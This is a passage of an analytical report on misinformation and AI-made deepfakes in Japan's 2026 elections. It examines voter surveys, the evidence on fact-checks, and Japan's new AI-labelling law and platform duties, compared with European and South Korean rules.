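Of all respondents, 51.4 percent had come across at least one of the claims, 45.9 percent had believed at least one, and 6.5 percent had passed one on in conversation or on social media.

The claim about condominiums, by far the best known, could spread without AI because it fits into one sentence that candidates and voters can easily repeat. The only claim in the survey that mentioned AI was the false one about the Centrist crowd, so the survey does not measure how many voters saw or believed an AI fake.

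The claim about condominiums also differs from the other four because it is a general explanation of prices, which people could have heard long before the campaign. Some of those who called it true may have meant only that foreign buyers are one cause among several, which is a smaller mistake than believing that Saito said something he never said. The claim's belief rate of almost 90 percent is therefore harder to interpret than the other rates.

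### Eighty percent of encounters

Respondents reported 1,585 encounters with the five false claims and had believed the claim in 1,267 of them, or 79.9 percent. Jiji Press reported that about 80 percent of voters who encountered the false information believed it, but the figure is a share of encounters, so a person who had heard three of the claims counts three times.

The share is higher when counted by person. If 51.4 percent of respondents had come across at least one claim and 45.9 percent had believed at least one, then about 89 percent of those who had come across a claim believed at least one. This measure is less demanding, because someone who correctly rejected two claims but believed a third still counts as having believed one.

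Other reports gave a lower figure. According to an English-language news item of 21 February, more than 65 percent of those who came across false reports believed them. This matches the lowest belief rate in the table, 65.1 percent for the claim about Takaichi's crowd, so it holds for each of the five claims separately. The 80 percent figure is the average over all encounters.

The average belief rate depends heavily on the condominium claim, which made up about half of all encounters. The rate for the other four claims combined was only about 70 percent. A survey with a different list of claims could easily have produced an average ten points lower, even if voters were just as easy to fool.

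Jiji Press also reported a different figure for the share of respondents who had encountered the claim about condominiums, around a quarter instead of 44 percent. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because with it the five exposure rates add up to about 1,580 encounters, close to the total of 1,585. With 25 percent, they would add up to only about 1,240.

Ogasawara found that false claims reached many voters and that most of those voters believed them. He did not compare people who had read a fact-check with people who had not, so his results do not show that the fact-checks failed. Perhaps few of the believers had seen a fact-check, which a newsroom can fix by reaching more people, or perhaps many had seen one and were not persuaded, in which case the newsroom has to write them differently.

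### Television as a source of false claims and corrections

People most often encountered the false claims on television. When Ogasawara asked where they had encountered them, 32.7 percent named television, 22.7 percent named news websites and apps, and 20.0 percent named social media. People who had encountered a claim on television were also the most likely to believe it, at 84.9 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for conversations with friends and family and 80.3 percent for news websites and apps.

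Ogasawara thinks the media probably passed on the claims from candidates' speeches and social media posts without verifying them. Broadcasters can hardly avoid this when they show a leaders' debate live.

The differences in belief between the sources are small and may come more from the claims than from the sources. The condominium claim had a high belief rate, so if people mostly heard it on television, television would have a high rate too. Some viewers may also have seen a report that debunked a claim and remembered only the claim. Ogasawara recognised that television news might have helped spread false information and called for careful reporting of fact-checks.

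Other research is more favourable to television. In the Chuo University researchers' December 2025 survey, people who watched television news were better at judging false claims, and the researchers suspect that warnings in the news helped. A communications ministry survey of 2,820 people in spring 2025 asked those who had passed on a false claim how they found out it was false. The most common answer, at 39.6 percent, was television or newspapers, according to *偽・誤情報を信じた人 47.7％に 総務省調査結果* (2025). Television can therefore spread a candidate's false claim in a debate and correct it in a later news programme, but the correction may not reach the same viewers.

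Ogasawara, who thought false claims had outpaced the news media, also said that individuals now find it difficult to check facts themselves and need easy access to reliable information. But in most of its advice to voters, the center asks them to do the checking.

### Why the 51.5 percent figure is out of date

During the campaign, The Decoder reported Yamaguchi's finding that 51.5 percent of survey respondents believed fake news to be true. The figure, which the center's booklet also cites, comes from the 2024 survey for GLOCOM, so it does not measure belief in the fakes of February 2026.

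Yamaguchi and his colleagues first asked 20,000 people across Japan, aged 15 to 69, about 15 false claims that had circulated in 2022 and 2023, on subjects such as health, war and politics. Thirty-seven percent had seen or heard at least one. For the main survey, the researchers chose 3,700 people from this group and 1,300 who had seen or heard none of the claims.

Like Ogasawara's 80 percent, the 51.5 percent is a share of encounters. The survey measured how often people believed these particular claims when they had come across them. The Decoder's wording suggests a broader finding, that about half of all people believe fake news.

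The communications ministry's survey of 2025 used a similar method and got a similar result.

| Survey | When | People surveyed | False claims | Encounters in which people believed the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLOCOM | February 2024 | 5,000 | 15 | 51.5% |
| Communications ministry | March–April 2025 | 2,820 | 15 | 47.7% |
| Toyo University | February 2026 | 1,793 | 5 | 79.9% |

The three surveys covered different claims, so they do not show that Japanese voters became much more gullible between 2025 and 2026. One popular claim about condominiums accounts for much of the high figure in the last survey. People in the GLOCOM and ministry surveys could also give an undecided answer, and about a quarter or more did.

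### What happened when people read a fact-check

Yamaguchi and his colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer than the surveys to testing whether fact-checks work. They showed people a false claim about Covid-19 vaccines and asked whether it was true. They then divided those who had not recognised it as false into four groups. Three groups each read a fact-check from a different source (the government, BuzzFeed Japan or a mass-media organisation), while the fourth read nothing. All four groups then judged the claim again.

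Among people who read the government's article, 49.7 percent then recognised the claim as false, compared with 53.9 percent for the article from BuzzFeed Japan, which Furuta once edited, and 58.8 percent for the mass-media article. The researchers concluded that about half of the people who read a fact-check changed their minds.

That is a large effect for a single article, but it probably overstates what the articles achieved. Some people change their answer when asked the same question twice, especially if the repetition makes them suspicious. The effect of a fact-check is therefore the change among its readers minus the change in the group that read nothing, which is smaller than the full figure if anyone in that group changed their answer too. The researchers also repeated the question right after people read the article, when it was still fresh in their minds.

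An election is a harder setting for fact-checks because voters have to come across an article and decide to open it, whereas the researchers gave participants the article to read. Beliefs about a party leader may also be harder to change than beliefs about a vaccine. There is little other Japanese evidence. A review for the communications ministry noted in March 2026 that most research on misinformation uses data from English-speaking countries.

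A more serious problem is that few people see fact-checks. In the 2024 survey, only 8.9 percent of respondents had ever visited any of the listed fact-checking sites. The center's site was the best known, but just 6.5 percent had seen it. Older people were the least likely to have visited such a site, and they vote more than the young. The center was 16 months old at the time and has published far more since, so its audience may have grown. The survey figures also leave out people who see its work only through LINE, YouTube or news reports.

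Platforms could have helped the fact-checks reach voters but mostly did not. Google shows summaries of fact-checks in some search results, and Meta labels posts that its partner organisations have checked. In February 2024, neither company had such an arrangement with a Japanese fact-checker.

People who visited fact-checking sites were better at recognising false claims but also more likely to spread them. They may just talk about the news a lot, and some could have shared a claim to criticise it.

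### The NHK study of the Miyagi election

Fact-checks reached far more voters in Miyagi, according to an online survey of 2,000 residents by Yamamoto (2026) in *Efforts to Examine Misinformation and Disinformation Circulated during the Miyagi Gubernatorial Election*, a study for the research institute of the public broadcaster NHK. Yamamoto focused on "14 Misdeeds", an image listing unverified allegations against Governor Murai, and on the "Kaho Q Check" series.

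More than 70 percent of those who voted had seen or heard about the image in some form, and nearly half of these said it had affected their decision. Nearly 30 percent had come across the fact-checks, and half of these said the articles had influenced how they voted. So about a third of those who voted reported being influenced by the image, compared with about 15 percent by the fact-checks.

A familiar local newspaper evidently has an advantage over a specialist website, and a race for governor gives it only a few candidates to cover. The fact-checks still reached fewer than half as many voters as the image did. By voters' own account, though, the fact-checks had about as much influence as the allegations among the people they reached.

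These accounts need some caution because people are not very good at explaining why they voted as they did. Someone who had always disliked Murai could say the image influenced them even if they would have voted against him anyway. An effect could also go in either direction, since some voters may have supported Murai, who won the election, because they thought the attacks were unfair. The answers do not show whether anyone believed an allegation, read the fact-check and then stopped believing it.

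In its draft recommendations of September 2026, Miyagi prefecture refers only to a greater risk that false information affected how people voted.

### Votes and results

In a Yomiuri Shimbun poll, 91 percent of respondents said they were worried that false information could change election results, and 82 percent had high expectations of fact-checks by newspapers and broadcasters, according to Asia News Network's *Over 90% of Japanese concerned about misinformation, disinformation on social media* (2025). Such worry can be widespread even if false information has never changed a result.

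The best evidence about the February election comes from Masao Matsumoto's polling company, which questioned between 260,000 and 270,000 people during the campaign. On 28 and 29 January, just after official campaigning began, 23 percent intended to vote for the LDP's candidate in their district and 12 percent for the Centrist Reform Alliance's. By 3 to 5 February, those figures had risen to 31 and 14 percent. For the proportional vote, the LDP rose from 23 to 26 percent and the Alliance from 12 to 13 percent.

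The LDP therefore had almost twice the support of its main rival before most of the campaign took place. Its lead in the districts then grew, so something during those days may have helped it, but Takaichi's speeches, the party's advertising or the real clips could have done so as easily as AI fakes.

Fakes are also unlikely to have decided who governs, because the LDP won 316 seats and needed only 233 for a majority. Its margin over the 310 seats needed for a two-thirds majority was only six, but losing a few more districts might not have cut its total. The party won so many districts that it ran out of candidates on its proportional lists and had to give up 14 seats to other parties. If it had lost a few more districts, some of the defeated candidates could have taken those seats.

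Furuta's argument that the LDP's landslide shows the limits of foreign influence operations applies only to material against Takaichi, such as the posts from the China-linked accounts. The landslide does not show whether fakes that flattered her had any effect, because they favored the side that won.

Nobody has measured whether reading a fact-check during the February campaign changed a voter's belief or vote. Ogasawara measured exposure and belief, the experiment for GLOCOM tested articles about vaccines, and Yamamoto relied on self-reports from voters in another election. To find out, researchers would have to question the same voters before and after some of them read a fact-check, which is difficult to organise for a snap election.

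On 20 September 2026, a week after the vote for governor of Okinawa, the center noted that no data so far showed that the false claims, abuse and AI deepfakes had decided the result. This was a fair statement of the evidence, but a week is too short for a careful study of voters, so there would probably have been no such data even if the deepfakes had changed many votes.

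## The laws and platform duties Furuta calls for

Furuta wants newsrooms to keep checking fakes, but he no longer thinks this can contain them. In his article for 明るい選挙推進協会's magazine, he compares fact-checking to treating symptoms, because checkers can start only after a fake has begun to spread. The figures support his view, since newsrooms published 96 fact-checks on an election that drew about 90,000 YouTube videos.

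He therefore wants Japan to design an "information environment" in which false material spreads less easily. He proposes regulating the platforms' algorithms, creating a legal duty to detect and disclose deepfakes, and teaching more media literacy in schools.

### Algorithms, payments and schools

Furuta's best evidence for regulating algorithms comes from the September 2026 race for governor of Okinawa. Six regional newspapers and Yuno Shibuya, an associate professor at the University of Tokyo, studied 7,819 YouTube videos about the race. The videos had about 183 million views, of which the official accounts of the two main candidates drew only about 1.5 percent. Of the 100 most-watched videos, 60 were negative about Governor Denny Tamaki and none were positive about him, while none were negative about Genta Koja, who won.

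Furuta (2026), in *候補者本人の声は、1.5%しか届かなかった*, suggests that the mood first tilted slightly against Tamaki, people seeking views then rushed to make videos on the popular side, and the recommendation system amplified the difference. This is plausible, but the figures cannot separate the system's effect from the audience's own preferences. Videos attacking an unpopular governor might do well under any system. A regulator would also have to define a fair set of recommendations, which is much harder than noticing a lopsided one.

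Payments may be easier to regulate. Researchers estimated that more than 90 percent of the near-identical messages on X after the Noto earthquake came from accounts whose owners did not normally use Japanese. The earthquake was Japan's first major disaster since X had changed its rules on payments to users. Shibuya considers this an example of how a change to a platform's design might change what people see, but says it does not prove that the payments caused the copying.

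Teaching in schools would take the longest to have an effect, because most voters left school long ago.

### The European and South Korean models

Furuta cites two foreign laws as examples for Japan. The first is the European Union's Digital Services Act, whose heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks their services pose to elections, including risks from their recommendation systems, and take steps to reduce them. The Act does not make false statements illegal, and it gives companies some choice of measures. But the European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

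The Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, ordering X to pay 120 million euros for misleading blue check marks, a poor public register of advertisements and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The case took two years and did not concern deepfakes. The Commission can evidently punish a large platform, but not fast enough to affect a clip that spreads during a 12-day campaign.

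South Korea bans campaigning with AI-made images, video or sound that people could mistake for real, even with a label, from 90 days before an election. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (roughly 35,000 dollars). The ban covers flattering fakes as well as attacks, so it could apply to fakes like Japan's invented pensioners.

South Korea's election commission made more than 10,000 deletion requests in a presidential election, according to J-CAST News. No newsroom could publish fact-checks on that scale. But the number also suggests that the threat of prison did not stop people from posting and that officials had to judge thousands of posts about candidates in a short time.

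Japan could not simply copy the 90-day period, because its prime minister can call a lower house election at any time. For the vote of 8 February 2026, the ban would have had to begin on 10 November, two months before the first reports of a dissolution.

### What Japanese law covered in February 2026

Japan has allowed online campaigning since 2013, and both voters and candidates can post campaign material. The official comparison of the old and new texts of the Public Offices Election Act shows that it had no rule on AI in February 2026. People who posted campaign material had to show an email address or another online contact. An account name can be enough, so the rule did little about anonymous clips. Users also had a duty to try not to harm an election's fairness through malicious slander.

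Candidates could ask a platform to remove a defamatory post. According to an industry guide from June 2025, the platform then risked a lawsuit from the poster if it removed the post, or from the candidate if it did not. A separate law on platforms protected them from the poster's claims in some cases, such as when the post lacked the required contact details.

The election law also made it a crime to publish false or distorted facts about a candidate in order to stop that person from winning. The penalty was up to four years in prison or a fine of up to one million yen. No offence specifically covered altering a party's campaign broadcast and posting the result online. To prosecute the person who altered the broadcast to show the Centrist leaders dancing, the authorities would have had to prove that the dance amounted to a false statement of fact and that the person wanted to keep the leaders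 from winning. Both would be hard to prove about a clip that many viewers took as a joke, so it is doubtful that the law covered it.

The law was even harder to apply to the invented pensioners, because the more serious offence required an intent to make a candidate lose, and people who flatter a candidate do not have that intent. A lesser offence covered false claims about who supports a candidate, but it is unclear whether an unnamed crowd would count as supporters.

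### The new duty to label AI images

*選挙SNS法案13日成立へ 24年兵庫県知事選など発端に議論 偽情報規制、AI表示義務化 参院政治改革特別委* (竜門, 2026) traces the debate about new rules to the 2024 Hyogo governor's race and other elections. Ruling and opposition parties agreed on 27 May 2026 to require AI labels, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Require Labels on AI-Created Content during Elections* (2026). The LDP, the Centrist Reform Alliance and other parties then jointly submitted a bill. Both of the named parties had featured in fakes in February, when invented pensioners praised the LDP and the Alliance's leaders were shown dancing.

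A lower house committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June, according to Shimbun Akahata, the Communist Party's newspaper. The full lower house passed it the next day, and the upper house passed it into law on 13 July. The official outline says the law takes effect on 1 March 2027 and will apply only to elections officially announced from that date.

Anyone who distributes election material online will have to show clearly on the viewer's screen that an image or video in it was made or altered with AI. The duty covers material that promotes a candidate or party. It also covers material meant to prevent someone's election, but only from the official start of the campaign until polling day. There are two exemptions:

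- alterations that people would generally consider minor
- images that nobody is likely to mistake for real footage, which the official summary says include illustrations and animation

The effect on the kinds of material that circulated in February 2026 would vary.

| Material | Label required under the new law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fake street interviews supporting a candidate | Yes | They look real and promote someone |
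| Invented pensioners cheering Takaichi | Probably | They look real, but a fan may deny campaigning |
| The dancing party leaders | Unclear | Viewers may recognise a joke, and its maker may not have wanted to influence the vote |
| AI grandmothers complaining about politics | Probably not | General complaints do not promote or oppose a candidate |
| The real crowd that people called fake | No | Nobody used AI |

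The law also has gaps. The labeling duty applies to images and video, so someone could post audio of a cloned voice without a label. A realistic fake attacking a candidate would not need a label either if it were posted before the official campaign. In 2026, the campaign started more than two weeks after the first reports of an election, which gave people time to post such fakes.

Furuta asks which alterations count as minor, and his newsletter on the American midterms uses the photograph from Michigan as a difficult case. A comparison with the original showed that ChatGPT had distorted the picture as well as brightening it. A person could break the Japanese rule without realising that the software had changed anything important.

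The law has no penalty for leaving out the label. The same amendment abolished the special rules on email, including the penalties for campaign emails that lack the sender's details. Honest campaigns will probably add the label, which may help voters and fact-checkers. But someone who wants voters to believe in an invented supporter has no reason to add it, and anonymous users risk little by ignoring the rule.

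### What platforms will have to do

Large platforms will also have to take "necessary measures" against the harm that illegal, false or distorted information does to elections, and report on them once a year. On 23 October 2026 the communications ministry published draft guidelines for these measures, with comments open until 24 November. 春夏冬 (2026), in *選挙の偽情報対策、大手SNSに推奨措置の指針案 収益化停止やAI画像の警告表示 総務省が意見募集*, describes nine areas of recommended action. Under the draft, companies could:

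- stop paying people who post material that may harm an election, and review payments based on views
- detect harmful AI images and videos themselves and warn users, even if the person who posted them added no label
- show official information from candidates and election authorities more prominently, and rank false information lower
- add a warning to posts that fact-checkers consider likely to be false
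- act against accounts that use software or many devices to post in bulk

These recommendations overlap a good deal with Furuta's proposals. Companies that warn users about unlabelled fakes would not have to rely on the honesty of the people who post them, and changes to payments could reduce the number of fakes people make. But companies may choose which measures to take, and nobody can punish them for choosing weak ones.

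The penalties concern reporting. A company that fails to give the minister a required report, or gives a false one, faces a fine of up to 500,000 yen. If it ignores an order to publish the required information, the fine can reach 100 million yen (about 640,000 dollars). A platform that does very little but reports this accurately would therefore avoid a fine. Hürriyet Daily News' *Japan tightens social media rules for elections* (2026) notes that the Japanese law, unlike European law, has no penalties for breaking its main rules.

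Furuta (2026), in *SNS規制は効くのか。誰が確かめるのか*, calls the draft's direction reasonable but points out that outsiders cannot check whether the measures work. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which researchers and fact-checkers used to follow posts, and data from X has become very expensive. The Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to obtain platform data, but Japan has no such system. Without one, a platform could report that it had warned users about thousands of fakes, and nobody could tell how many it had missed.

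He also wants platforms to explain the basis and accuracy of their AI warnings. A candidate whose real photograph receives a warning should have a quick way to get it corrected. This matters a lot in a short campaign, because a false warning on a photograph of a real crowd would seem to confirm the kind of rumour that spread in February.

Three donors to Furuta's center, Google, Meta and LY Corporation, are among the companies that the ministry has designated as large platforms. He risks annoying them by asking for legal duties on them, which makes his position more credible. But rules that encourage platforms to work with fact-checkers could bring the center more work and perhaps more income.

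### The posters in Amagasaki

In November 2026, AI-generated faces appeared on official poster boards in Amagasaki, a city in Hyogo. Twelve candidates were competing for one city council seat, and at least four had posters that seemed to show people who did not exist, according to News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan*. Some showed men with tattooed arms, and others handsome older men. An official who had met one of the candidates said the man on the poster looked completely different.

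The election commission had no legal basis for removing the posters. Parliament had tightened the rules in 2025, after people used the boards in the 2024 Tokyo governor's race for sexual images and material unrelated to any candidate. Anyone who uses a poster to advertise a business now faces a fine of up to one million yen, according to Shinagawa ward's summary of the change. A poster must also show the candidate's name clearly and must not damage another person's reputation or offend public decency, but it does not have to show the candidate's own face.

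The new labelling duty covers only material distributed online, so it will not close this gap. From March 2027, a candidate who posts a realistic AI portrait on X will need to label it, but can put the same picture on a wooden board without a label.

The harm also differs from that of a deepfake of a known politician. A poster without a photograph is legal, so voters have no general right to see a candidate's face. But a realistic picture of someone else is worse than no picture, because voters may think they know whom they are choosing. Local governments may also pay for such posters. In Amagasaki, eligible candidates could claim up to about 610,000 yen (3,900 dollars) for printing.

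A rule on AI would solve only part of the problem. Either Hikoharu Konishi, a former prefectural assembly member, or his secretary had filed the papers for all four candidates. When officials asked that the candidates appear in person or send copies of identity documents, Konishi reportedly replied that he found the exchanges unpleasant. The officials had little power to insist. Stricter identity checks would help them whether a misleading portrait was AI-generated or an old photograph of somebody else.

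### The free-speech objection

The Amagasaki officials said that freedom of political activity and expression prevented them from ordering a poster removed just because its picture was misleading. Lawmakers gave a similar reason for leaving penalties out of the July law. Ichiro Aisawa, one of its sponsors, told parliament that companies should choose their own measures and not be punished for their choices, so as to respect free expression as much as possible. Furuta accepts that strict state rules could make people afraid to speak, but he expects the situation to get worse if nobody acts.

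If a platform faces a large fine for leaving a false post up but no penalty for removing a true one, its safest policy is to delete anything doubtful. The ministry's draft tries to prevent this excessive deletion by asking companies not to delete posts carelessly when other measures are available. It also doesn't list examples of harmful posts, because companies might treat such a list as a request to delete.

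This caution also leaves it unclear what counts as false. Kazunori Kawamura, a professor at Takushoku University who sits on a ministry study group, told J-CAST News that the authorities cannot control false information without a clear standard. Otherwise, a company might treat a video of one lawmaker as fake and accept a similar video of another. He also thought that the allegations about smear videos from Takaichi's camp had made the ruling parties reluctant to discuss the details. If so, the standard is vague partly because politicians with a stake in it were reluctant to discuss it.

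In his slides on fact-checking in practice, Furuta raises several questions about having public bodies do the fact-checking themselves. Some people might prefer this, since public bodies have more money than the center and reach every town. Furuta asks who would find doubtful claims, who would select and check them, and who would answer criticism. He also asks how far a public body should go, and whether its work might become censorship.

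The hardest of these problems is choosing which claims to check. A prefecture that checks rumours about its own governor has a reason to pick the ones it can refute and ignore those that are true. The center also faces accusations of bias, but it has no power over the people it checks, and readers can turn to another newsroom. An election commission has a stronger case for providing facts about its own work, as Miyagi's did when it told the center that nobody had stolen ballot papers.

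Furuta does not say exactly where censorship begins. When a public body publishes a correction, people can still read the original claim and compare the two. The risk of censorship is much greater when officials can have a post removed, especially if the claim concerns someone who controls their budget or appointment. This is a reason for Japan to be careful about the South Korean model, even though it deals with far more material than fact-checkers can.

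Private fact-checkers would also gain influence if platforms used their verdicts to attach warnings to posts. If a platform had added warnings based on the center's faulty article about the party leaders' debate, the mistake would have affected many people who never read the article. Platforms that rely on fact-checkers will therefore need a fast way to hear complaints and correct mistakes.

Labels are easier to defend than deletion because people can still post and watch the material. But a joke may lose some of its effect when its maker has to explain that it is not real. The exemption for images that nobody would mistake for real footage covers the most obvious jokes, but not the most realistic ones.

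### The local elections of 2027

The first large test of the new rules will be Japan's nationwide local elections in April 2027. The labelling duty and the platforms' new obligations will have been in force for only a few weeks by then. The platforms will probably publish their first annual reports too late to help during the campaign.

These will be the first nationwide local elections since disinformation became a serious problem in Japan, according to Furuta. He warns that fact-checkers will not keep up with so many short campaigns at once. Campaigns last seven days for city councils and only five in towns and villages, and the center took five days to check a single poster of Genta Koja. Campaigns for governor last 17 days, longer than the lower house campaign of February 2026.
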